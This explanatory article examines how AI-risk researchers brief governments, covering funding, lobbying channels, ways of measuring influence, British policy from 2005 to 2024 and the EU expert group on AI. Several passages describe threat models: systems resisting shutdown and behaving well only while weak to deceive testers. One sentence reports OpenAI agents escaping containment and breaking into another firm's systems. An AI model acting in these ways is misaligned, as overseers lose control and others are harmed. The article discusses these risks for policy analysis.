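# How philosophers and researchers brief policymakers and the public on AI risk, and what it changes

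## Who briefs whom about AI, and how an effect could be shown

Since the mid-2000s, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have tried to persuade governments and the public that AI could transform society or escape human control. They testify to legislative committees, meet politicians in private, sit on official expert groups, sign open letters, write scenarios for security officials, and teach. By 2026 the effort had funders, lobbyists and well-financed opponents. It is hard to establish whether the effort changes anything, because opinions and laws also change for other reasons.

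### What the warnings are about

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) lists what would probably count: AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a world-changing technology; AI that could perform the tasks behind most full-time jobs, or behind more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people; or a surveillance or weapons technology with effects on the same scale. Karnofsky wanted a term with weaker requirements than the alternatives, so a system that greatly sped up one important science could qualify even if it were useless at everything else. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative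 AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, which is a problem for anyone who has to explain it to a minister in a short meeting.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion. It means AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word with a 2014 book of that name, and later definitions differ slightly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, while the accompanying press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says most cognitive tasks.

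In the United States the word has also acquired an official meaning that has little to do with any of these. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that for now the new phrase has the same statutory meaning as the old one, and that a proposal for a new legal definition was due by late November. An American official who spoke of super intelligence in October 2026 may therefore have meant any kind of AI, including software as ordinary as a spam filter. This makes counts of the word in federal documents meaningless as a measure of how far the idea has spread.

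An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world war from which humanity recovered would not count. Philosophers still disagree about the concept's exact boundaries. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to judge a catastrophe by its eventual outcome or by how the prospects looked at the time. Suppose a civilisation collapses and seems certain never to recover, but then does. Its collapse was an existential catastrophe if we judge by the prospects at the time, but not if we judge by the outcome. Parliamentary committees hear little of this debate, and the term used there is usually "extinction".

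The argument that transformative AI or superintelligence would be dangerous is based on the difficulty of controlling it, since neither is dangerous by definition. Researchers do not know how to give a very capable system goals that reliably match human ones, which they call the alignment problem. A system with other goals would have a reason to resist a shutdown, since a shutdown would keep it from reaching them, and it might succeed if it were more capable than its overseers. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics among AI scientists, replies that such machines would have no intrinsic desire for self-preservation. That may be right, but the argument depends only on survival being useful to the machine as a means to its other goals.

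### Why the message goes to governments

Much of what these people want is beyond the power of any one company. The Future of Life Institute asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. If one firm stopped, its rivals could carry on, so a ban needs a state, and probably several. Hendrycks and colleagues appeal to governments on other grounds. They argue that advances in AI could upset the balance between great powers, and that easy access to expert-level hacking and virology could let small groups cause a catastrophe. Defence ministries already regard these matters as their responsibility.

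The companies have conceded part of the point. Also on 29 September 2026, the heads of six of them joined Trump in a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, as Arnold & Porter noted. Opponents of regulation argue that it would slow a valuable technology. Some people who want regulation fear that talk of distant catastrophe will distract legislators from rules on present harms, which would bind the companies sooner.

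### Who does the briefing, and who pays

University academics have the strongest claim to independence because a tenured philosopher's salary doesn't depend on what legislators decide, although outside grants often fund the research centres where they work. AI scientists bring technical authority, but many work for, advise or own shares in the companies under discussion. Some people hold more than one role, such as Max Tegmark, who researches AI as a professor at MIT and is president of the Future of Life Institute.

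Think-tank researchers and campaigners depend on donors, and in the United States the tax code shapes what each may do. Research charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, can offer donors a tax deduction but face strict limits on lobbying, while 501(c)(4) advocacy groups may lobby freely but offer no deduction. The essay *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that this has left research well funded and political advocacy short of money. The experience of the Center for AI Policy, whose staff lobbied Congress directly for safety legislation, fits that account. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that the field's traditional donors would not fund the center and that it had thirty days before it would have to close.

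Those donors are few. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Coefficient Giving's grants at $400 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026, and Longview Philanthropy's at $60 million and $350 million in the same years. Some of the money appears in more than one row of the bulletin's table, so the amounts cannot simply be added together. Campaign groups also fund one another. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, the Future of Life Institute received a very large grant from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and made a fairly large one to Encode, a group that campaigns on AI legislation.

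Critics see a conflict of interest here. Crozier reported that allies of the AI company Anthropic back organisations that warn the public about AI (*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, 2026). Ties of this kind go back years, and some have been openly declared. In his 2016 post, Karnofsky named Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, as one of three close friends whose technical advice he relied on most. Such ties are a reason to check a briefer's claims against other sources, but they do not determine whether the claims are true.

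Former company staff know the laboratories from the inside, speak more freely than current staff, and no longer draw a salary there, though some may still hold shares. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the newsletter writer thezvi observes that interviews about existential risk tend to feature former employees because companies discourage current ones from discussing it, and takes this as evidence against the theory that the warnings are marketing. It is decent evidence about what the companies want their staff to say in public, but it has no bearing on the motives of outside donors.

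By the autumn of 2026 money was also reaching elections directly through super PACs, American committees that may spend without limit on a race so long as they do not give to the candidate. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that one industry-backed group, Leading the Future, had $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife and $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and was active in at least 48 congressional races. Donors concerned about AI safety responded by funding PACs of their own. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, and Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, both described the surge in mid-October, and Hashim and Irwin added that Leading the Future had reported no new donations in the latest quarter.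 Some of the safety money is hard to trace, which Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises. A member of Congress who heard a quiet briefing that month may well have had one of these committees spending in their own race.

### The channels

Giving evidence to a legislative committee is the most formal way to inform policymakers. The committee opens an inquiry, takes written submissions and holds a hearing, usually in public, to question some of the people who sent them. The record survives, so anyone can check later whether the committee took up what a witness asked for. A briefing is a private meeting in which experts or advocates explain an issue to a policymaker or staff. It leaves much less of a record, and often the only account comes from the people who gave the briefing.

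Governments also appoint expert groups to draft guidelines or reports. Unlike witnesses, members of these groups write official text, but they have to agree on it with all the other members, including those from industry. The organisers of a public statement instead write a short text themselves and then collect signatures. Signing takes little effort, and a raw count can mislead. At one point, the Future of Life Institute showed 71,390 signatures under its superintelligence statement, 5,000 of which came from a parallel petition by another organisation, Ekō.

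Security officials are used to scenarios (detailed stories of how events might unfold) and tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments or companies while an organiser introduces new developments. Both make an abstract risk concrete, and the author of the scenario decides in advance what the danger will be. Lectures and university programmes are meant for people who may hold office in ten or twenty years, so their effect on policy is the slowest to appear and the hardest to trace.

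### Five outcomes that people confuse

Campaigners and their critics both talk of "impact", and the word covers at least five things:

1. Having heard of the issue.
2. Believing it, in the sense of agreeing that the risk is real.
3. Ranking it high among other concerns. Pollsters call this salience.
4. Taking a public position, for instance by signing a statement or asking a question in the chamber.
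5. Changing law or spending.

Voters can see AI as a danger without ranking it high among their concerns. thezvi cites figures from the American pollster David Shor in which 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. AI came 22nd in Shor's list of 39 issues, about level with crime, even after a sharp rise in attention. Campaigners sometimes blur the difference between similar poll answers. In the Future of Life Institute's own national poll, 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development and 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Tegmark summarized the result as 95% who "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo, including people who may have wanted only somewhat stricter rules.

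A briefing can change a legislator's beliefs without changing what she does. A backbench member of parliament might attend a briefing on superintelligence, find it convincing, and say in a survey a month later that AI is one of the country's three most serious problems. But if the hospital in her constituency is about to close, her party has no policy on AI, and no vote on it is coming, she may sign nothing and ask no questions about it. The briefing would then appear to have worked in a survey of legislators' priorities but not in a search of the parliamentary record.

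People also don't always move up the list in order. A politician can sign a statement as a favour to a colleague without having thought about it, and a law can pass on a subject that voters consider a low priority. Some acts that look like policy change only express a position. In the United Kingdom, a member of Parliament who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill, but few of these become law, so introducing one shows little beyond the sponsor's position.

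### How anyone could tell

Claiming that a briefing had an effect means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers look for a substitute.

The best way to show an effect is a randomised trial, which assigns people or offices by chance to receive a briefing or not. The two groups then differ only by luck, so any later gap larger than luck would produce can be credited to the briefing. Suppose a researcher briefs 50 legislative offices, leaves 50 alone as a control group, and expects 30% of offices to act without any prompting. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far luck alone tends to move it, is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50), or about nine percentage points. (A rise from 50% to 56% is six percentage points.) By the usual convention, the gap has to reach about twice the standard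 error, here some 18 points, before anyone can rule out luck, and few meetings have that large an effect. Adding offices would help, but each one takes staff time and access, and a legislature has a limited number. Legislators and their staff also talk to one another, so the control group hears the arguments second-hand. If a briefing moves opinion by 20 points and half of the control group picks up the full effect this way, the trial will show a gap of only ten points. Survey experiments, which randomise what ordinary people read on a screen, avoid most of the work of arranging briefings, but they usually measure opinion minutes later, among people who will never vote on a bill.

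In a pre/post survey, which is cheaper still, the organiser asks an audience the same questions before and after an event and reports the change, as happened around one public lecture at Harvard. The main flaw is self-selection: people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk differ from those who stay away, and those who stay to fill in the second form differ from those who leave. Some respondents also give the answer they think the speaker wants. Without a comparison group, the organiser also can't separate the effect of the event from that of the news. Shor found that the salience of AI rose as much in a single week of 2026 as in the whole year before, according to thezvi. A survey that straddled that week would have made almost any event look very effective, even one unrelated to AI.

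A third approach compares similar campaigns. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compare two American efforts of the 2000s. Advocates of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars over many years on research, coalition-building and local organising, and Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Advocates of a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions also had vast resources, along with support from large companies and a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt allow that the difference may have been mainly luck. They also point out that most campaigns fail, as cap-and-trade did, so anyone who studies only the winners will credit tactics that the losers also used. The method is limited because no two campaigns are really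 alike. ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians, for example, have no obvious counterpart on another subject with the same budget, parliament and headlines.

The remaining method is to trace the sequence of events: who met whom, what they asked for, what the government then did, and whether the wording or timing of its action suggests a link to the meeting. Most knowledge of AI outreach rests on this method. A bill that repeats an unusual phrase from a briefing paper is fair evidence that somebody read the paper. It is much weaker evidence that the bill would not otherwise exist, because other possible causes usually occur at the same time. In the autumn of 2026, for example, American legislators were hearing from briefers just after OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped containment and broken into another company's systems, and while super PACs on both sides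 were buying advertisements. Several organisations will claim credit for any law that follows.

Teles and Schmitt conclude that evaluating advocacy is a craft that depends on trained judgement, and that donors should assess organisations over many years instead of single campaigns. Not everyone accepts that objective evidence has such a small role, and a later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review treats the question as open. Their advice is more useful to a foundation with a hundred grants than to someone who wants to know whether one meeting changed one decision. For that, the minutes, drafts and recollections of the people who received the briefing are better evidence than anything the briefers have written about it.

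## Oxford and Cambridge philosophers and the British government, 2005 to 2024

Much of the British outreach on AI risk began in two university institutes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with money from James Martin, who had also funded the interdisciplinary school that housed it. Sandberg (2024) gives a detailed history of the institute in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and warns that his account is not unbiased because he worked there. The institute started with three salaried researchers besides its director and spent its first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement. It turned to AI almost by accident, after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own.

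The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Oxford institute's administrator, became its first executive director. Rees was also a member of the House of Lords.

Until 2016, Martin's school, the reinsurer Amlin and a few private donors funded the Oxford institute. The institute raised money more easily after Bostrom's book appeared. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, but much of the second grant went unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had so little capacity to hire people.

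### The argument as policymakers met it

Most steps in the argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sound less strange than its conclusion. Once a machine can improve its own design, it could soon become superintelligent. It would not necessarily have good aims, because high intelligence is in principle compatible with almost any goal, including a trivial one. Almost any goal would also give a system reason to acquire resources and resist being shut down. A system that understood this might behave well while it was weak, so good behaviour in testing would be poor evidence of how it would act later. If it got far enough ahead of everyone else, nobody could correct a mistake in its goals. Bostrom concludes that people need to solve the problem of control before superintelligence exists, because they may not get a second attempt.

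The book gives no single probability for the danger, which makes it hard to place on a government's list of risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten. He estimates about one in thirty for engineered pandemics, about one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change, and one in six for all risks together. Ord reads the surveys of AI researchers as giving roughly an even chance that AI will outperform people at almost every task within the century. His one-in-ten estimate for AI then implies a risk of about one in five if such machines arrive (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1).

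Ord gives caveats about the number that people often leave out when they repeat it. It is his own judgement and does not come from a model or a record of past cases. He says each of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which for AI means about 3% to 30%. He has already allowed for humanity recognising the danger and acting on it, and would have given a higher figure for business as usual. His estimate for AI is the largest in his table, but he also calls AI the most speculative case for a major risk in the book, so that estimate has the least evidence behind it.

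### Ways into Westminster

The term "existential risk" appeared in an official British publication well before the pandemic. In 2014 Nick Beckstead and Ord contributed a chapter called "Managing existential risk from emerging technologies" to the annual report of the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations the following year. Sandberg names eight staff members whom the British Parliament invited to present, and adds that several junior researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy. His list is good evidence that the researchers had access to policymakers, but it doesn't show what anyone did with their advice.

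Parliament's first two inquiries into AI dealt mainly with other issues. The Commons Science and Technology Committee studied robotics and AI in 2016 and called for a standing commission, based at the Alan Turing Institute, on the social, ethical and legal implications. A year later the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, with a similarly broad remit. The Lords Select Committee on AI, under Lord Clement-Jones, reported in April 2018, mostly on data, jobs, bias and the prospects of the British AI industry. It proposed five principles for a national code, the last of which would deny AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". This principle covers power that people deliberately give to AI, not the power Bostrom worried it might gain without anyone intending it.

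The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations gave the institutes more regular access to politicians. All-party groups are informal clubs of MPs and peers who share an interest. They cannot summon ministers, and an outside body often does their paperwork. This one grew out of work by Cambridge students on how policymaking could represent people who are not yet born. The theme was broad enough to attract members who cared about climate change and had never thought about superintelligence, but it also made the group poorly suited to pressing demands specific to AI. Lord Bird's private member's bill on the wellbeing of future generations, modelled on a Welsh law of 2015, came from the same movement and never became law. Sam Hilton, who ran the group's secretariat, co-wrote a major policy report with Ord, and Tildy Stokes, also on its staff, advised on a paper for the United Nations.

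By 2021 the academics also had professional help from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that connects them with policymakers. Its founders knew how Whitehall worked. Angus Mercer had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development and, before that, a manager at a public affairs consultancy, according to the profile *Angus Mercer* from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Sophie Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently the Cabinet Office, according to the centre's profile *Sophie Dannreuther*.

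### "Future Proof" and the Lords inquiry

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) set out a plan for protecting Britain from extreme risks, and opened with the country's rebuilding after 1945. In the Future of Humanity Institute's press release, Mercer singled out pandemics and AI. He noted that the government had already promised an AI strategy, a National Resilience Strategy and a biosecurity review, and wanted extreme risks to be central to all three. This was sensible lobbying, since it is easier to influence a document that officials are already writing than to get a new one commissioned. Because the government had promised these documents anyway, only their contents could be evidence that the lobbying worked.

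In 2021 Ord proposed a more specific way to organise the work, with "three lines of defence" in British risk management. The proposal is in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*, and the phrase comes from the corporate world. The people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate office under a chief risk officer checks on them, and independent auditors check on both.

Six months after *Future Proof*, the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning made a similar proposal in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). It recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a new Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards, audit the country's preparations and publish independent analysis.

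The institutes had several opportunities to suggest the idea to the committee. Five of *Future Proof*'s eleven authors gave evidence. Ord, Hilton and Gregory Lewis did so in writing, Piers Millett in person, and Cassidy Nelson both ways. The Cambridge centre sent a submission, and its researcher Simon Beard appeared in person. Three of the twelve committee members declared ties to the centre. Rees had helped to found it, and Lord Browne and Lord Triesman were visiting researchers there.

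In the passage leading up to its recommendation, however, the committee cites the chairman of the Nuclear Industry Association, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the former minister Oliver Letwin and Brian Collins of the National Preparedness Commission, but not Ord. Banks and insurers have employed chief risk officers for decades, and the committee heard from several insurers. Ord may still have contributed, because committees don't footnote every influence, but the title "chief risk officer" is not enough to show that he did.

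The Oxford institute's contribution is easier to trace in biology. The peers quote Nelson on how fast the tools for engineering a biological weapon are advancing, and Millett on how much good it would do just to carry out the existing biosecurity strategy. They then recommend renewing and implementing that strategy. They also quote Millett's warning that some very unlikely events have effects too large to ignore, which is close to the basic argument for studying existential risk.

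AI is less prominent in the report. The committee took evidence on it, and its witnesses included Beard and Stephen Cave, who directed another Cambridge centre, focused on the future of intelligence. The report has boxes on climate change, solar storms, biological security, Covid-19, a volcanic eruption and a damaged reservoir, but none on AI.

The House of Lords committee also did not adopt the philosophers' central concept, existential risk. The Cambridge centre's *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee* had offered a classification of extreme risks that included existential ones. The committee instead settled on high-impact events that would cause widespread damage and compromise the government's strategic objectives. That wording would cover a severe enough flood, and it does not distinguish disasters from which humanity recovers from those that permanently end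 its prospects. Bostrom and Ord's case depends on that distinction.

Covid-19 is a serious rival explanation for most of this, because people could see without a philosopher's help that the forecasting had failed. The Lords appointed the committee in October 2020, during the pandemic. Its chairman, Lord Arbuthnot, called the virus a wake-up call in PoliticsHome's *Covid is a harsh reminder that we must start planning*. He opened a House of Lords (2023) debate on the report by recalling that officials had expected a flu pandemic and thought that a coronavirus might kill up to 100 people. By the time of the debate, about 211,000 people had died.

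Ord's side saw the pandemic in much the same way. Ord and Dannreuther urged the government to use the opportunity and welcomed its "new-found attention to extreme risks". Most plausibly, the pandemic created an audience for proposals the institutes already had ready. Other witnesses would probably have suggested much the same reforms to risk management, but it is less clear who would have replaced Nelson, Lewis and Millett as witnesses on engineered pathogens.

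### What ministers and the United Nations adopted

The *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* appeared under Boris Johnson, and the Resilience Framework of December 2022 set out a fuller plan. Ministers created the post of head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office and promised Parliament an annual statement, but they did not create the independent office or the Government Chief Risk Officer. The committee had wanted a body that could criticise the government from outside, which a civil servant who reports to ministers cannot easily do.

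Some smaller requests succeeded. The peers had complained that the confidential National Security Risk Assessment covered only the next two years, which leaves out most slow or rare dangers. The government later extended the period to five years for risks that involve no malicious intent. The change suits anyone worried about AI, but the strongest pressure for it probably came from inside the government. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". The government then published a new Biological Security Strategy in June 2023, as both the peers and the Oxford researchers had wanted.

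The institutes' more ambitious international plans made no progress. Two months after the Lords reported, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022) renewed the case for reform in *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*. Ord and colleagues wanted the chief risk officers of different countries to meet every year, and a light framework among UN members that could grow into a treaty, backed by Security Council resolutions. No such treaty exists. Britain had declined to appoint a chief risk officer, so it would have had none to send to the meetings.

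On AI, the best evidence of influence is a sentence in the National AI Strategy of September 2021, in which the government says it takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A pandemic would not explain that sentence, and "non-aligned" is a term used by people who had read Bostrom or talked to someone who had. But the drafters could have picked it up from AI companies in London as easily as from Oxford. In the strategy, the government promised further work on catastrophic risks but placed no new duty on anyone building AI.

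The philosophers' influence on two later documents is harder to judge. *Future Proof* had recommended that the government keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons. In the Defence AI Strategy of 2022, the government made a narrower commitment, promising to maintain human political control of those weapons however AI was used. The public National Risk Register of August 2023 listed AI as a chronic risk, but by then ChatGPT had been available for most of a year and ministers were preparing the Bletchley summit, so the listing is little evidence of the philosophers' influence.

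In September 2021, Prime Minister Johnson quoted *The Precipice* to the UN General Assembly, borrowing Ord's comparison of humanity to a reckless adolescent. Sandberg counts this as a sign of influence. The speech brought the book a very large audience but left out its ranking of dangers. Johnson was speaking about climate change, which in Ord's table is about a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe this century.

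Ord had more influence over wording at the United Nations itself. He advised the office of Secretary-General António Guterres on *Our Common Agenda*, the plan for the organisation's future that Guterres published the same month. Ord stressed that "future generations" should not simply mean young people. Guterres proposed a special envoy for future generations and a regular report on global risks, and called for more work to identify "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks". That phrase comes from the institutes' field, although Guterres had long described climate change as an existential threat.

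The envoy has an older history. *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (2021), a paper commissioned for the same agenda, thanks Ord and Stokes. It also thanks the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, the World Future Council and Edith Brown Weiss, a law professor who has written about fairness between generations since the 1980s. The UN would very likely have proposed something for future generations even if the Oxford institute had never existed.

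### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that the probabilities are guesses. The House of Lords committee made a related complaint about the government's own estimates of likelihood, which it found could be uncertain by at least a factor of ten, especially where there are no statistics. It doubted that they should guide priorities. Ord's range for AI, about 3% to 30%, also spans roughly a factor of ten, and he has no past cases to work from.

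One reply is that a government that declines to estimate a risk usually ends up treating it as zero. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave another in a 2010 paper, arguing that when experts calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that they have made a mistake can be larger than the probability they calculated. Both are good replies to anyone who says that the danger from AI is negligible. They don't show that the right figure is one in ten rather than one in a hundred, though even one in a hundred would be alarming for a risk of this kind.

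The peers' solution was to stop relying on forecasts and build general resilience, so that the country could recover from whatever happened. That works for floods, blackouts and many pandemics, where reserves and trained volunteers help regardless of the cause. It works poorly for Bostrom's scenario, in which the more capable system prevents recovery. A government that accepted the AI argument would have to act in advance, so it would need some idea of how likely the danger is.

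Critics also say that a small group of friends and colleagues has been advising governments in the name of humanity. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of the Oxford institute and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge one argued that the field was unrepresentative and relied too heavily on one vision of a technological future. The British record gives them some support. The 2022 paper by Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer carried the names of three organisations that already had ties to each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh had come to Cambridge from the Oxford institute, and Mercer's think tank had worked with both on *Future Proof*. A minister could have mistaken the paper for independent agreement.

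In the Lords, at least, the circle was a small part of an inquiry that heard 85 witnesses in person and received 99 written submissions. The peers with ties to Cambridge declared those ties. A field of a few dozen people will also keep supplying the same names until more people join it. This is a fair excuse for the early years but a weaker one after 2018, when money was plentiful.

The third objection concerns longtermism, the view that how we affect the very long-run future is among the most important moral issues of our time. Much of the philosophical case for reducing existential risk relies on the enormous number of people who might live later. A legislator may reasonably answer that she represents people who are alive now. The Treasury also gives less weight to later benefits. At its standard discount rate of 3.5% a year, £100 of damage avoided thirty years from now counts as about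 £36 today.

In *The Precipice*, Ord appeals to the interests of people alive today, to what we owe past generations and to the virtues of a prudent civilisation, as well as to the interests of future people. If the risk is anywhere near one in ten, people alive today have reason enough to worry. The argument depends more on the long future when the probability is small or the danger far off, and in those cases a sceptic about longtermism has a real disagreement with Ord. The Lords committee avoided the question. It too criticised the Treasury's discounting, but argued that prevention is cheaper than cure, citing research which found that disaster reduction saves about four times what it costs.

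### The closure, and where the staff went

The Oxford institute had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic, and then shrank for reasons that had little to do with the British government. Sandberg blames the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, getting the money into the institute's account still took 308 emails, and an administrator there named that amount of work "the Oxford". In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* repeats Sandberg's explanation and attributes it to him. This is only one side's account, and the faculty would presumably give a different one.

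The largest team, Allan Dafoe's Governance of AI Program, had already left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, partly to escape the faculty's rules. Dafoe went to Google DeepMind. Jan Leike, who took part in the institute's discussions of AI safety, worked at DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. Ord stayed in Oxford at another centre, and Nelson joined Mercer's think tank.

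Jade Leung, who co-wrote *Future Proof*, went from Oxford to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the British government's new AI Safety Institute. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Critics who think the circle is too narrow see her career, which runs from a donor-funded institute through an AI company into Downing Street, as an example of the problem. It also gave her more direct influence than any recommendation in *Future Proof*, because she could now advise on policy from inside the government.

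## Thomas Metzinger in the European Union's expert group on AI

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher of mind at the University of Mainz, had a formal advisory role, unlike Ord and his colleagues, who advised the British government from outside. From 2018 to 2020 he belonged to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission set up to write ethics guidelines for AI and advise on policy and investment. He represented the European University Association (EUA), whose members include about 800 universities.

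Before he joined the expert group, Metzinger had already asked political institutions to adopt a minimal but sufficient set of ethical and legal limits on AI. He did so in a lecture at the European Parliament in October 2017, which the Parliament later published as *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* (Metzinger, 2018). In the group, he had a chance to draft some of those limits himself.

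### How the group worked

The group had 52 members. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including the trade associations brought industry's total to 26, half of the group. Ten members came from consumer and civil rights organisations, and four were experts in ethics. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped found the Cambridge centre, was also a member. The Commission chose Pekka Ala-Pietilä as chairman. He was a former president of Nokia and sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

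The balance reflected what the Commission wanted. According to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), officials told members that Europe lagged behind the United States and Asia in AI investment and had to catch up. They also asked for an ethical framework that was neither overambitious nor theoretical. Companies are well suited to advise on investment, but the same 52 members also had to agree on the ethics.

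The European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), a set of slides from October, divides the group's guidelines into core values, implementation, a checklist and "Red Lines". Metzinger was responsible for the red lines together with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Subgroups had to deliver text quickly, in three waves, the first due on 21 October and the last on 3 December. McKinsey and Accenture were among those on call to help with facts.

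### How the red lines disappeared

For Metzinger and Bergmann, a red line was a use of AI that Europe should never allow. They held several workshops and, according to Klöver and Fanta, proposed to rule out research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. In an article for the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, Metzinger added to the list AI that people can no longer understand or control.

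The European Commission's agenda for 8 November still listed "Red Lines" as a working subgroup. Less than six weeks later, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which put most of these subjects under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". The members admitted there that they had not agreed on how far the listed areas raised concerns. They insisted that people must always know whether they are dealing with a machine. They supported a European Parliament resolution on autonomous weapons but noted that such weapons could also reduce collateral damage. On scoring citizens, they asked for transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out, although they had written in an earlier section that governments should never systematically score citizens.

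Metzinger recalled in his article that Ala-Pietilä had gently asked him whether "non-negotiable" could be removed, and that industry members then insisted on deleting "red lines" as well. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, had ensured the deletion. Digitaleurope declined to comment. The Commission's papers confirm that the group planned a chapter on red lines and then dropped it, but the account of who was responsible comes from two members on the losing side.

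The final guidelines of April 2019 set out seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability, with a checklist that companies can use to assess themselves. Where principles conflict, developers should weigh them and document the trade-off. The guidelines do describe some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and not open to trade-offs, so Metzinger's complaint that no non-negotiable principles were left is slightly too strong. But the group removed the list of uses that would violate these rights, so a company can agree that dignity is absolute and still sell facial recognition to the police.

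Different members opposed the passage on long-term risks. In the December draft, the group mentioned artificial consciousness and AI that improves itself without supervision, and reasoned that a very low probability could still matter if the harm were very high. In a footnote, it warned that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully, an argument close to Bostrom's. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in. Floridi had argued in a 2016 Aeon essay that truly intelligent machines were utterly implausible and that worrying about them was a distraction from real problems.

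The final text kept a short paragraph recommending regular assessments of long-term concerns. It moved the examples into a footnote, with the comment that many members considered them unrealistic. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) wrote that he had helped Metzinger with some late drafting and that none of it had survived. Industry may also have wanted the passage removed, but according to the published account, two academics forced the change.

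### "Ethics washing"

Metzinger publicly criticised the guidelines as soon as they appeared. He used the term "ethics washing" to describe companies organising and paying for ethical debates to postpone binding law. In the extracts from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on their subject. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he said he wanted universities to take the debate "out of the hands of the industry".

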